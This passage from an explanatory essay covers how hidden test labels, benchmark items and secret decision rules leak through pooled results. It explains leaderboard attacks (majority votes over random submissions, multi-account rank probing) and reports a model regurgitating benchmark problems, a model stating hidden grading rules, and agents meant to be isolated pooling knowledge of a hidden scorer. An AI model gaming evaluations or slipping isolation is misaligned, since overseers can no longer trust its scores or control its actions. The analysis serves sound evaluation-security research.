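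Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works despite such rounding. The contestant submits many random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and answers each question as the majority of the kept lists do. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also uses the lists that score worse, by reversing all their answers. Each list is then right about 51.3% of the time, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With $k$ lists and $n$ labels, the share of labels it gets right is about

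$$\Phi\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

| Random lists submitted | Share of 1,000 labels the majority gets right (about) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 4,000 | 94% |

In Zheng's simulation, the score climbed to about 80% within 1,000 submissions, but the contestant would still do no better than a coin toss on new questions.

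Kaggle limits how often each contestant may submit, but contestants can divide the work because the lists in this attack do not depend on earlier scores. A hundred contestants with ten submissions each would each reach about 53% alone, or about 79% if they pooled their scores once at the end.

A score reveals the same information whoever receives it. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) therefore models everyone who uses a data set as one analyst who sees every earlier answer before choosing the next question. Its extreme example is data science competitions, where hundreds of people test their ideas on the same data. A guarantee that holds against this analyst also holds against any group, however much its members share.

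### How many questions can a test set answer?

A test score is supposed to estimate how well a model would do on all the cases it might meet, of which the test set is a sample. If developers fix their $k$ models before seeing any scores, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With 10,000 test examples, developers could score about $10^{20}$ models with only a 5% risk that any score is off by more than five percentage points.

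The guarantee disappears when developers choose models adaptively, that is, in light of earlier scores. Hardt and Ullman proved that no computationally efficient method can accurately answer more than about $n^3$ adaptively chosen questions, where $n$ is the number of examples. In *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, Steinke and Ullman (2014) lowered this limit to the order of $n^2$, or roughly a hundred million questions for 10,000 examples. The limit cannot be much lower, because an earlier method manages about $n^2$ by adding carefully chosen noise to its answers. A site that reports raw scores does far worse, because about $n$ submissions of random lists can make its scores badly misleading.

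The proof uses a technique for catching film pirates. A distributor puts different marks in each customer's copy, so it can trace a pirated film even if several customers combined their copies to blur the marks. In the proof, the test examples replace the customers. The analyst asks questions whose answers reveal which examples the host holds, removes each one she identifies from her later questions, and continues until she knows nearly the whole sample. She can then find a question on which the sample is unrepresentative of the population. Steinke and Ullman's analyst needs about $n^2$ questions for all the examples together, whereas Hardt and Ullman's needs about that many for each example.

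This result rests on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- The host has limited computing power. A host with unlimited power could answer exponentially many questions, unless each example has a very large number of features, on the order of $n^2$.
- There are far more possible cases than test examples. If the test set covered nearly every possible case, all its answers would be right.
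- The analyst knows the population that the examples came from, though not which examples the host drew.

Real developers rarely know the population that well, and they submit models they hope are good rather than questions designed to expose the sample. A test set may therefore still be reliable after $n^2$ submissions, but beyond roughly that number, no efficient host can guarantee accurate scores to everyone who might ask.

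### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get around the limit by answering fewer questions. Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

With a margin of ten percentage points, a score can improve only about ten times. By Blum and Hardt's count, everything a contestant learns from 1,000 submissions then fits into about 183 bits. Ordinary scores on 1,000 labels can carry about six bits each, so 1,000 of them could carry several times the 1,000 bits needed to specify the labels. The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to

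$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for ordinary scores under attack. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the Ladder's limit by about a quarter.

This kind of protection makes the scores coarse. Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about a thousand examples to show scores to the nearest ten percentage points, and about a million to show them to the nearest one. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets its own margin by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would explain. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality through it, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed. But Zheng showed that a contestant could climb this version's leaderboard by starting with half yeses and half noes and swapping one pair of answers at a time.

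Pooling is a more basic problem for the Ladder, which keeps a separate record for each contestant and so assumes that nobody uses several accounts. Zheng proved a limit on the error that grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double the limit. Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, and only the rounding still protects the labels. The same is true when a thousand contestants share their first scores. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one record for each rank on the leaderboard, so a new account does not start a new record.

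Publishing only exact ranks doesn't solve this either. In another of Zheng's attacks, two accounts submit lists that differ in one answer, and their ranks show which answer is right. The lower-ranked account then copies the better list and changes another answer, which is right only if the account overtakes the other one. Two cooperating accounts can work through the entire test this way, whereas a lone contestant would learn something only when she happened to overtake somebody else.

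### What happened on Kaggle

Researchers can use Kaggle competitions to check how much of this happens. Kaggle splits the hidden labels into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winners. If contestants have fitted their models to the public labels, they should score lower on the private part than on the public one.

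*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that such comparisons frequently reveal significant overfitting, where scores on the reused labels are too high. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little overfitting in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within two percentage points in either direction. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had not split its labels randomly and the other four had very small test sets or data from very few people. One of these had only 90 public examples, while Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000.

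One speech recognition competition had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. If the labels had been yes-or-no, the scores of 24,263 random lists of guesses would have been enough to recover nearly 99% of the public labels. Yet the best tenth of submissions did about one percentage point better on the private examples than on the public ones. In most of the largest competitions, more sensitive tests found more small gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but it hardly affected the results.

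Contestants had little reason to attack the public labels, because only the private score wins prizes. This may be the main reason results in practice were so much milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt add that anyone who uses the scores only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is effectively following the Ladder. The number of answer options also matters, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) considers it as a reason image benchmarks have lasted so long. A random guess among a thousand options is almost always wrong, so its score reveals very little.

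Contestants' models also tend to resemble each other. In the photo competition, the best submissions failed on roughly the same examples, so thousands of scores may reflect far fewer separate ideas. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured a related effect by training 36,000 models. In each run, they chose the best of 30 training settings twice, once by test set score and once by score on separate validation data. On two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in over 40% of runs. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. However, each run compared only 30 settings, far fewer than thousands of coordinated submissions.

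Contestants sometimes share a discovery that fits only the public labels. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a competitor's account of a Kaggle contest, describes people discussing a default rule, for one type of puzzle, that raised public scores and lowered private ones. The competitor's best private score, 0.860, came from a submission that scored only 0.844 publicly, lower than several submissions that did worse privately.

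So ordinary competition seldom makes a large test set unreliable. We can learn much less from Kaggle about what a group would achieve if it tried to recover the labels, or if the public score determined who won the prize.

### When the public score is the prize

For companies that sell AI models, a high place on a public leaderboard is valuable in itself. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. The secret criterion is the users' taste and the prompts they will write next.

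Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model and publishing only the best. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in early 2025. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.)

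Testing many versions can raise a score through luck alone. On average, the best of 27 equally good models will score about two standard errors above their true level. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, so the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points.

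Arena, the site's operator, replied that these margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the highest score exploits that noise. Arena's stronger objection is to the paper's simulation, which gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. Arena says the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate is compatible with the 20 points above, because more votes make each score less noisy. Arena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes arrive, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

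New votes correct for luck, but a company keeps what it has learned about the users. Each participating model gives its developer more prompts and votes to study. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 30% between them. A company with many models can therefore pool results that its competitors do not see.

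Singh and colleagues tested how much such data help by training versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share of Arena data in the mixture rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model had mostly learned what this kind of test rewards. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. If users do prefer the new answers, it would also be unfair to call the whole gain gaming.

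LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) allows every company to test several unreleased model versions. LMArena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how much difference such hidden testing makes. Versions of one model resemble each other, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. In their examples, 27 versions counted as between 5 and 19 independent tries. They also checked 394 claims on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to support the claim even without any hidden testing, so for most places on that leaderboard, ordinary noise is a bigger problem than hidden testing.

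### How worn are newer benchmarks?

Some hidden benchmarks are small enough for the theory to be worrying. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the ARC Prize, a competition in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, which is about $n^2$ for $n = 100$. The organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. But the competitors weren't one analyst with access to every score, and a random guess at a whole puzzle is almost never right, so most of these scores probably revealed very little about the answers.

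*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, publishes one part of its questions and never releases the part that its leaderboard uses. For the first 13 models, scores on the two parts differed by at most 0.16 points. If a later model does much better on the published part than on the unreleased part, its developer has probably trained it on the published questions.

Such training can expose a benchmark's content without anyone inferring it from scores. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school maths problems to match a popular public test, and the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13% on the new problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence. After answering a test question, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems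 in HumanEval, a public programming test. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.6, the lowest, when every reproduced example counted as wrong.

The same paper looks at grading rules that a benchmark hides from the systems it tests. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated such rules in 23.3% of its attempts at a set of computer tasks, while its predecessor never did. In a repeat with one attempt per task, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older model on one. Some of these may be good guesses. In one example, the rules were the usual ranges of the four voices in a choir, which are in any harmony textbook. Guessing is a weaker explanation for another result, in which the model kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it.

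A developer whose model has learned the hidden rules no longer needs to pool results to infer them. Colombia's officials likewise didn't need pooled results once they had the poverty formula.

### AI agents as the observers

An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with some independence, can also collect results itself. Copies of an agent are easy to make. If each copy gets one result an hour, a thousand copies need about ten minutes to collect 168 results, the minimum for the twenty-feature lender's list. The copies can also share every result almost instantly, which removes the delays that make cooperation less useful for people who rarely meet.

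Whether a thousand copies of an AI system are as informative as a thousand different observers depends on what they contribute. If they submit different applications and record the lender's answers, each one adds information to the pool, because the lender's random mistakes don't depend on who applied. If they all submit the same application, they learn only about that one case. If they vote on what the results mean, they will tend to make the same mistake.

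*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Replacing weak models in a pool with strong ones may therefore reduce its variety, even if the strong ones come from different companies.

Yang and Chen compared five versions of one small model, each trained further in a different way. The correlation between two versions' results on individual questions was 0.94 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.40 on GSM8K, a test of school maths. If errors of judgement were correlated to the same degree, the average of any number of versions would be at most as informative as about 1.1 independent opinions at the MMLU correlation and 2.5 at the GSM8K correlation. Exact copies would probably resemble each other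 even more, since they would differ only through chance and their different experiences.

Pooling guesses, even among many AI agents, does not replace observing results. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated pooled what they knew about a hidden scorer, yet wrongly believed that it made a particular check.

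Suppose a thousand copies of an agent have all read the same guide for borrowers and therefore believe that the lender refuses everyone without a landline. Their agreement is no more evidence than the guide alone. If the lender never makes mistakes, a single approval of someone without a landline would prove them wrong. At a 30% noise rate, about sixty results from such applicants would usually show whether the lender refuses them all or treats them like everyone else.

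## What can the measurer do to make a secret last longer?

According to the lifetime formula, a secret lasts longer when fewer people pool their results, when each person gets fewer results, or when each result carries less information. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), the legal scholar Peter Swire arrived at much the same list by thinking about booby traps. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser falls in, but if he survives and tells his friends where the pit is, they walk around it.

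Swire (2004) concludes in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that hiding a defence works less well the more often attackers attack it, the more they learn from each attempt and the more they tell each other. All three affect whether the next attack is, in effect, a first attack. Swire uses this to explain why secrecy protects a military base better than a computer firewall, which hackers can probe repeatedly with little effort.

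The measurer probably has least control over communication. ETS's settlement with Kaplan stopped one company from collecting GRE questions, but candidates were soon posting them on websites. Still, network security experts told Swire that knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, because many hackers followed other people's instructions and could not continue if a step failed.

The measurer can drop some of the secret criteria between rounds of measurement and add new ones chosen at random. Even parties that had worked out all the old criteria would then not know all the current ones.

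### Replacing the rule

Two thousand applicants who pool their answers need at least a month to infer the twenty-feature lender's list. If the lender draws a new list at random every two weeks, they get only about 77 answers about each list, less than half the minimum needed to infer it, and even a correct guess goes out of date when the lender draws the next list.

This works only if the new list is independent of the old one, because a pool that knows the old list can quickly work out a small revision. If the lender swaps one of five listed features for one of the other fifteen, there are only 75 possible new lists, and about 52 answers, or ten days' worth, could be enough to identify the right one. If the lender rotates among ten lists that the pool has already inferred, 28 answers could be enough to tell which one is in use.

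Trying to look unpredictable can also help the analyst. During the Second World War, the Germans changed the settings of their Enigma cipher machine every day. According to Swire, they did not allow a letter to stand for its neighbour at one stage, because that seemed too easy to guess. Allied codebreakers discovered this habit, which left them fewer combinations to test. Similarly, suppose everyone knows that the lender's lists always contain five features. A pool needs at least 117 answers to infer a randomly drawn list, but only 97 if it knows the old list and that the lender never uses a feature in two lists in a row.

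A bigger difficulty is that the lender's list has to predict who will repay. If only eight of the twenty features predict repayment, every useful list must come from those eight. There are 256 such lists, and parties who pool their results and know the eight features could identify the current list from about 67 answers, however often the lender draws a new one.

Exam boards have more freedom, since thousands of different questions can test the same skill. They can approximate what cryptographers call a one-time pad, in which each key encrypts a single message, so breaking one message doesn't help break the next. After the 2002 GRE case, ETS did something similar by retiring each version of the paper exam once it had been used.

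The alternative is to reuse questions that candidates may have seen. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), a review of methods for producing questions by computer, cites several studies showing that leaked questions become easier and distinguish less well between strong and weak candidates. The test may also partly become a test of memory. Candidates differ in whether they know about the leaked questions and are willing to memorise them, which puts honest candidates at a disadvantage. Monitoring can show which questions have leaked, but *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019), a study of people who take the same reasoning test many times, points out that this is little use to an examiner without replacements.

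Replacing a rule also burdens people who were not trying to game it. Swire recalls having to change passwords every 90 days in a government job, just after memorising the old one. The lender's honest applicants could lose much more. Someone may spend a year building up savings because they counted under the old list, then find that they don't count under the new one.

### Several versions at once

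Swire also suggests selling standard software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack on one copy would not necessarily work on another. The lender could apply this idea by drawing ten independent lists and assigning each applicant to one at random. If decision letters state which list the lender used, a pool needs about 168 answers for each list, or 1,680 in all. For 2,000 applicants, the minimum time rises from one month to ten. If the letters don't say, the pool needs even more answers, because the applicants also have to work out which answers came from the same list.

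Again, the full gain requires independent lists. If all ten lists agree about fifteen features and differ only in the other five, the pooled parties have to learn the common part only once. The secret then contains $15 + 10 \times 5 = 65$ bits instead of 200, and about 550 answers could be enough, which is a little over three times the original 168 rather than ten times.

Versions that differ more protect the secret better but are harder to defend as fair. Two applicants with identical features may get different decisions only because the lender assigned them to different versions. Examiners have the same problem. Wang et al. (2022), in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions*, note that many adaptive exams rotate several question pools for security, and that scores and pass decisions must be comparable across pools to be fair.

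Dividing a stock of questions into several pools makes it more secure only under certain conditions. Zhang and Chang worked out those conditions by comparing several pools with a single large one, assuming that many candidates share questions and that the computer picks each candidate's questions at random. They measured security by the number of leaked questions a later candidate should expect to meet.

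A simple calculation shows why conditions are needed. As noted earlier, when twenty earlier candidates each remember ten questions from a stock of 400, or 2.5% of it, a later candidate recognises about 16 of her 40. If the measurer divides the stock into four pools of 100 and assigns each candidate to one at random, an earlier candidate has a one-in-four chance of having had the same pool as the later one, and would then remember 10% of it. A quarter of 10% is again 2.5%, so the later candidate still recognises about 16 questions on average.

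Using several pools of questions helps if the people who share questions are concentrated in one pool. If all twenty had the same pool, a later candidate who also gets it will recognise about 35 questions and everyone else will recognise none, so the average falls to about nine. If exactly five of them had each pool, the average rises slightly above 16, so four pools are a little worse than one. An examiner can therefore gain more by using the pools one after another, so that people who memorise questions this month see only this month's pool. This matters because Yi and colleagues found that theft does the most damage early in a pool's life. However, the examiner must not reuse a stolen pool. Zhang and Chang propose an adjusted-pool approach, intended to be more secure than either a single pool or several ordinary ones.

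Random pools are more useful in adaptive exams, where the computer would otherwise keep choosing the same questions. *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools* (1994), an ETS report, concluded from simulations that choosing a pool at random before each test was a satisfactory way to handle continuous testing, though ETS would still have to refresh or replace the pools over time. *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates* (Barrada, Olea and Abad, 2008) simulated a 25-question adaptive exam with a stock of 2,100 questions. Dividing the stock into seven pools cut the overlap between two candidates' tests to about a fifth of what it had been. No question could then appear on more than about one test in seven, so the computer had to use questions it would otherwise rarely use.

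The typical error in the ability estimates rose by only 0.02, on a scale where candidates' abilities had a standard deviation of one. Capping how often each question could appear worked almost as well. If examiners let some questions belong to several pools, it matters which ones they choose. Lim (2011), in *The effectiveness of using multiple item pools to increase test security*, simulated exams in which every candidate knew the most overused questions, and found that scores were more accurate when each of those questions belonged to only one pool.

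### Deliberate mistakes

The lender could also make its answers less reliable. Raising the noise rate from 30% to 40% cuts the information in each answer from 0.119 bits to about 0.029. The minimum number of answers needed rises from 168 to about 690, so the secret lasts roughly four times as long, or four months instead of one with 2,000 applicants.

But the lender now misjudges 800 of those 2,000 applicants a year instead of 600. It refuses more people who would have repaid and lends to more who won't. The noise adds three months to the secret's minimum lifetime, while ten independent lists would have added nine without any extra random mistakes. Noise helps an accurate lender even less. A lender that never erred could lose its secret in four days, and would have to start misjudging 600 people a year to make it last a month.

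Randomising only the borderline cases does less damage to the lender's decisions. If the lender tosses a coin for the 10% of applicants closest to the cut-off, it misjudges about 5% of all applicants, and these are people it was already unsure about. These mistakes hinder an analyst who tests applications near the cut-off more than they hinder a passive pool.

### Saying less, or saying it later

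Measurers can make each result less informative by giving less detail. If a lender that applies a rule with twenty weighted features without error says only "approved" or "refused" instead of giving exact scores, a pool of applicants needs on the order of 460 results instead of 21 to learn the rule to within 5%. With 2,000 applicants a year sharing their results, that takes about twelve weeks instead of four days. The Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm for machine learning competitions, similarly publishes a new score only when it clearly improves on the team's previous best.

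Honest applicants also lose this information. Someone who missed the cut-off by one point gets the same letter as someone who missed it by forty, and can't tell that paying off a small debt would have been enough. She also can't tell whether a clerk mistyped her income.

Delay postpones every answer without making it less informative, so it works best together with replacement. If the lender holds every decision for three months and also draws a new list every three months, each answer arrives after the lender has stopped using the list it describes. If the lists are independent, the pooled answers give no useful information about the current one. Few borrowers would wait three months, but an exam board can combine delay and replacement more easily because candidates expect to wait for their results.

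Some defences reveal nothing when attackers meet them. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without learning that it exists. The lender could quietly record which applicants opened a savings account the week before applying, to estimate how many are gaming its list. But once it refuses people on those grounds, applicants can start to infer the check from the refusals. British intelligence faced this problem in the First World War after decrypting the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico. Using the telegram risked showing Germany that Britain could read its codes, so Britain made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

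### What secrecy costs the measurer

All these remedies assume the lender is better off when applicants don't know its rule. Ghalme and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing a lender that publishes its rule with one that uses the same rule in secret. Both expect some gaming and set their standard high enough to allow for it. Their "price of opacity" is the secretive lender's error rate minus the open lender's.

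Suppose the lender wants to approve people whose honest score is at least 50. It knows that applicants will raise their scores by up to ten points to get a loan, so it sets the cut-off at 60. If it publishes the cut-off, the right people get loans. If it keeps it secret, applicants act on their best guess.

| Honest score | Knows the cut-off is 60 | Believes it is 58 | Believes it is 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
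| 48 to 50 | Does nothing, refused | Rises to 58, refused | Does nothing, refused |
| 50 to 52 | Rises to 60, approved | Rises to 58, refused | Does nothing, refused |
| 52 to 58 | Rises to 60, approved | Rises to 58, refused | Rises to 62, approved |
| 58 to 60 | Rises to 60, approved | Does nothing, refused | Rises to 62, approved |
| 60 to 62 | Does nothing, approved | Does nothing, approved | Rises to 62, approved |

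Applicants who believe the cut-off is 58 are wrong only about scores between 58 and 60. But the lender refuses everyone with an honest score between 50 and 60, because they stop just short of the real cut-off. Ghalme and colleagues call these people the enlargement set, meaning everyone who gets a different decision because they respond to a guess instead of the rule itself. A guess that is too high does less damage because it discourages only those between 50 and 52, although some other applicants make more effort than they need to.

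People in the enlargement set always lose, since the lender would have approved them under an open rule. The lender loses only if they deserved approval. If some of them did not, secrecy corrects a mistake that the open lender would have made. Such corrections can't outnumber the open lender's mistakes. So if the enlargement set contains a share $E$ of all applicants, and the open lender misjudges a share $e$, the price of opacity is at least

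$$(E - e) - e = E - 2e.$$

If the open lender misjudges 6% of applicants, secrecy must make its decisions less accurate whenever it changes the outcome for more than 12%.

Ghalme and colleagues compared an open lender with a secretive one in a simulation using records of 20,222 Prosper loans. The open lender was nearly as accurate as a simple rule that nobody gamed, which would have been 84% accurate. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, the secretive lender's error rate was about nine percentage points higher than the open lender's. The gap was still about four points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. In a simpler simulation with one feature, the gap levelled off at about 30 points, although by then the applicants' guesses were almost exactly right.

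Secrecy hurt creditworthy applicants most when they had few results to learn from. The secretive lender then refused roughly half of those whom the open lender would have approved. Ghalme and colleagues conclude that secrecy puts people with few social connections at a disadvantage. They illustrate this with members of Prosper's social network, assuming that each could see the results of friends and friends of friends. One poorly connected applicant could have earned approval at a reasonable cost, but wrongly believed it would cost too much. Another would have been approved without changing anything. Only one of her contacts had been approved, however, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused.

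These figures come from simulated applicants and use Prosper's own risk scores in place of actual repayment. The comparison also assumes that a secretive lender sets its standard as if everyone knew the rule. A lender that could predict its applicants' guesses could allow for them, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which the price of opacity was negative. Pooling should usually lower that price by improving applicants' guesses, but it also leaves the lender with less of a secret.

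### When applicants know only the old rule

Frequent changes can make the lender's own task harder. Shao and colleagues consider a decision-maker that is still learning whom to approve, while applicants know its past rules but not its current one. Applicants respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each rule has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one that followed it. Hiding the current rule instead of publishing it can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

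The extra mistakes happen because applicants are slow to forget old rules. They keep preparing for them even after the lender has found the right one, so the lender keeps misjudging them. Shao and colleagues address this by changing the rule less often. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their method waits for twelve mistakes before each update. This conflicts with the advice to keep changing the rule.

Hiding the rule can also prevent the lender from learning. Suppose three types of applicant can all make themselves look like a fourth type, and the lender currently refuses all four. If the applicants know this, they have no reason to change anything, so the lender sees each applicant's real type. When one of them proves to have deserved a loan, the lender learns which type to approve in future. If the applicants don't know the rule, they may all imitate the fourth type, hoping for approval, and the lender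 can't tell which type it misjudged. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to the number of types that can imitate the same one.

Both multipliers are worst cases for a decision-maker that follows a fixed procedure and faces an unlucky sequence of applicants. The model also assumes that a perfect rule exists and that the lender finds out whether the people it refused deserved a loan, which real lenders usually don't.

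### Publishing part of the rule

A lender can also reveal only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a technology firm that tells job candidates which topics an interview will cover, and a lender that says it ignores collateral. In the paper's model, applicants start with shared beliefs about which rules are likely, and the lender can truthfully rule out some of those rules.

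In one of their examples, in round numbers, applicants' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 200. Those with at least 190 deserve a loan, and everyone would work to raise their score by up to 100 points to get one. If the lender publishes its cut-off, the best cut-off is 200. Everyone with an honest score of 100 or more then raises it to 200. The lender wrongly approves those with honest scores between 100 and 190, so it judges only 55% of applicants correctly.

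Now suppose the cut-off of 200 is secret, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 180 and a 10% chance that it is 200. Someone with 180 points could go up to 200, but this would take 20 points of effort, and the extra 10% chance of a loan is worth only 10 points to her. Going up to 200 is worthwhile only for people who already have more than 190 points. These are exactly the people who deserve a loan, so the lender judges everyone correctly.

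In this example, the lender does just as well by saying nothing, because applicants already consider only two cut-offs. But suppose they also consider a cut-off of 120, and think there is an 80% chance that the cut-off is 120, an 18% chance that it is 180 and a 2% chance that it is 200. If the lender stays silent, only people above 198 reach 200, and it wrongly refuses those between 190 and 198, who are 4% of all applicants. If it announces that the cut-off is not 120, it restores the nine-to-one odds of 180 over 200 and judges everyone correctly again. Partial disclosure is then better than silence or full disclosure.

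This success depends on applicants believing something false, and comparing their letters would quickly correct that belief. In the two-cut-off case, 45% of all applicants raise their scores to exactly 180 and are refused. Any one of their letters proves that the cut-off is above 180. Once applicants compare letters, they all know that it is 200, and the lender's accuracy falls back to 55%. Even without pooling, the best disclosure can be hard to find. Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when applicants' beliefs can take any form, though they give efficient methods for some simple beliefs.

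Partial disclosure may also be fairer. Avasarala and colleagues studied two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. When people weigh what a lender reveals against their prior beliefs, the gap between the groups is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency.

Swire recommends weighing how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders, for example by letting outsiders find flaws. Designers of modern encryption publish the method so that experts can test it, and keep secret only a key that the user can replace. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus and the scoring but keep the questions secret. A lender could publish its general method too, but if only eight features predict repayment, any part it kept secret would be harder to replace than a key or a set of exam questions.
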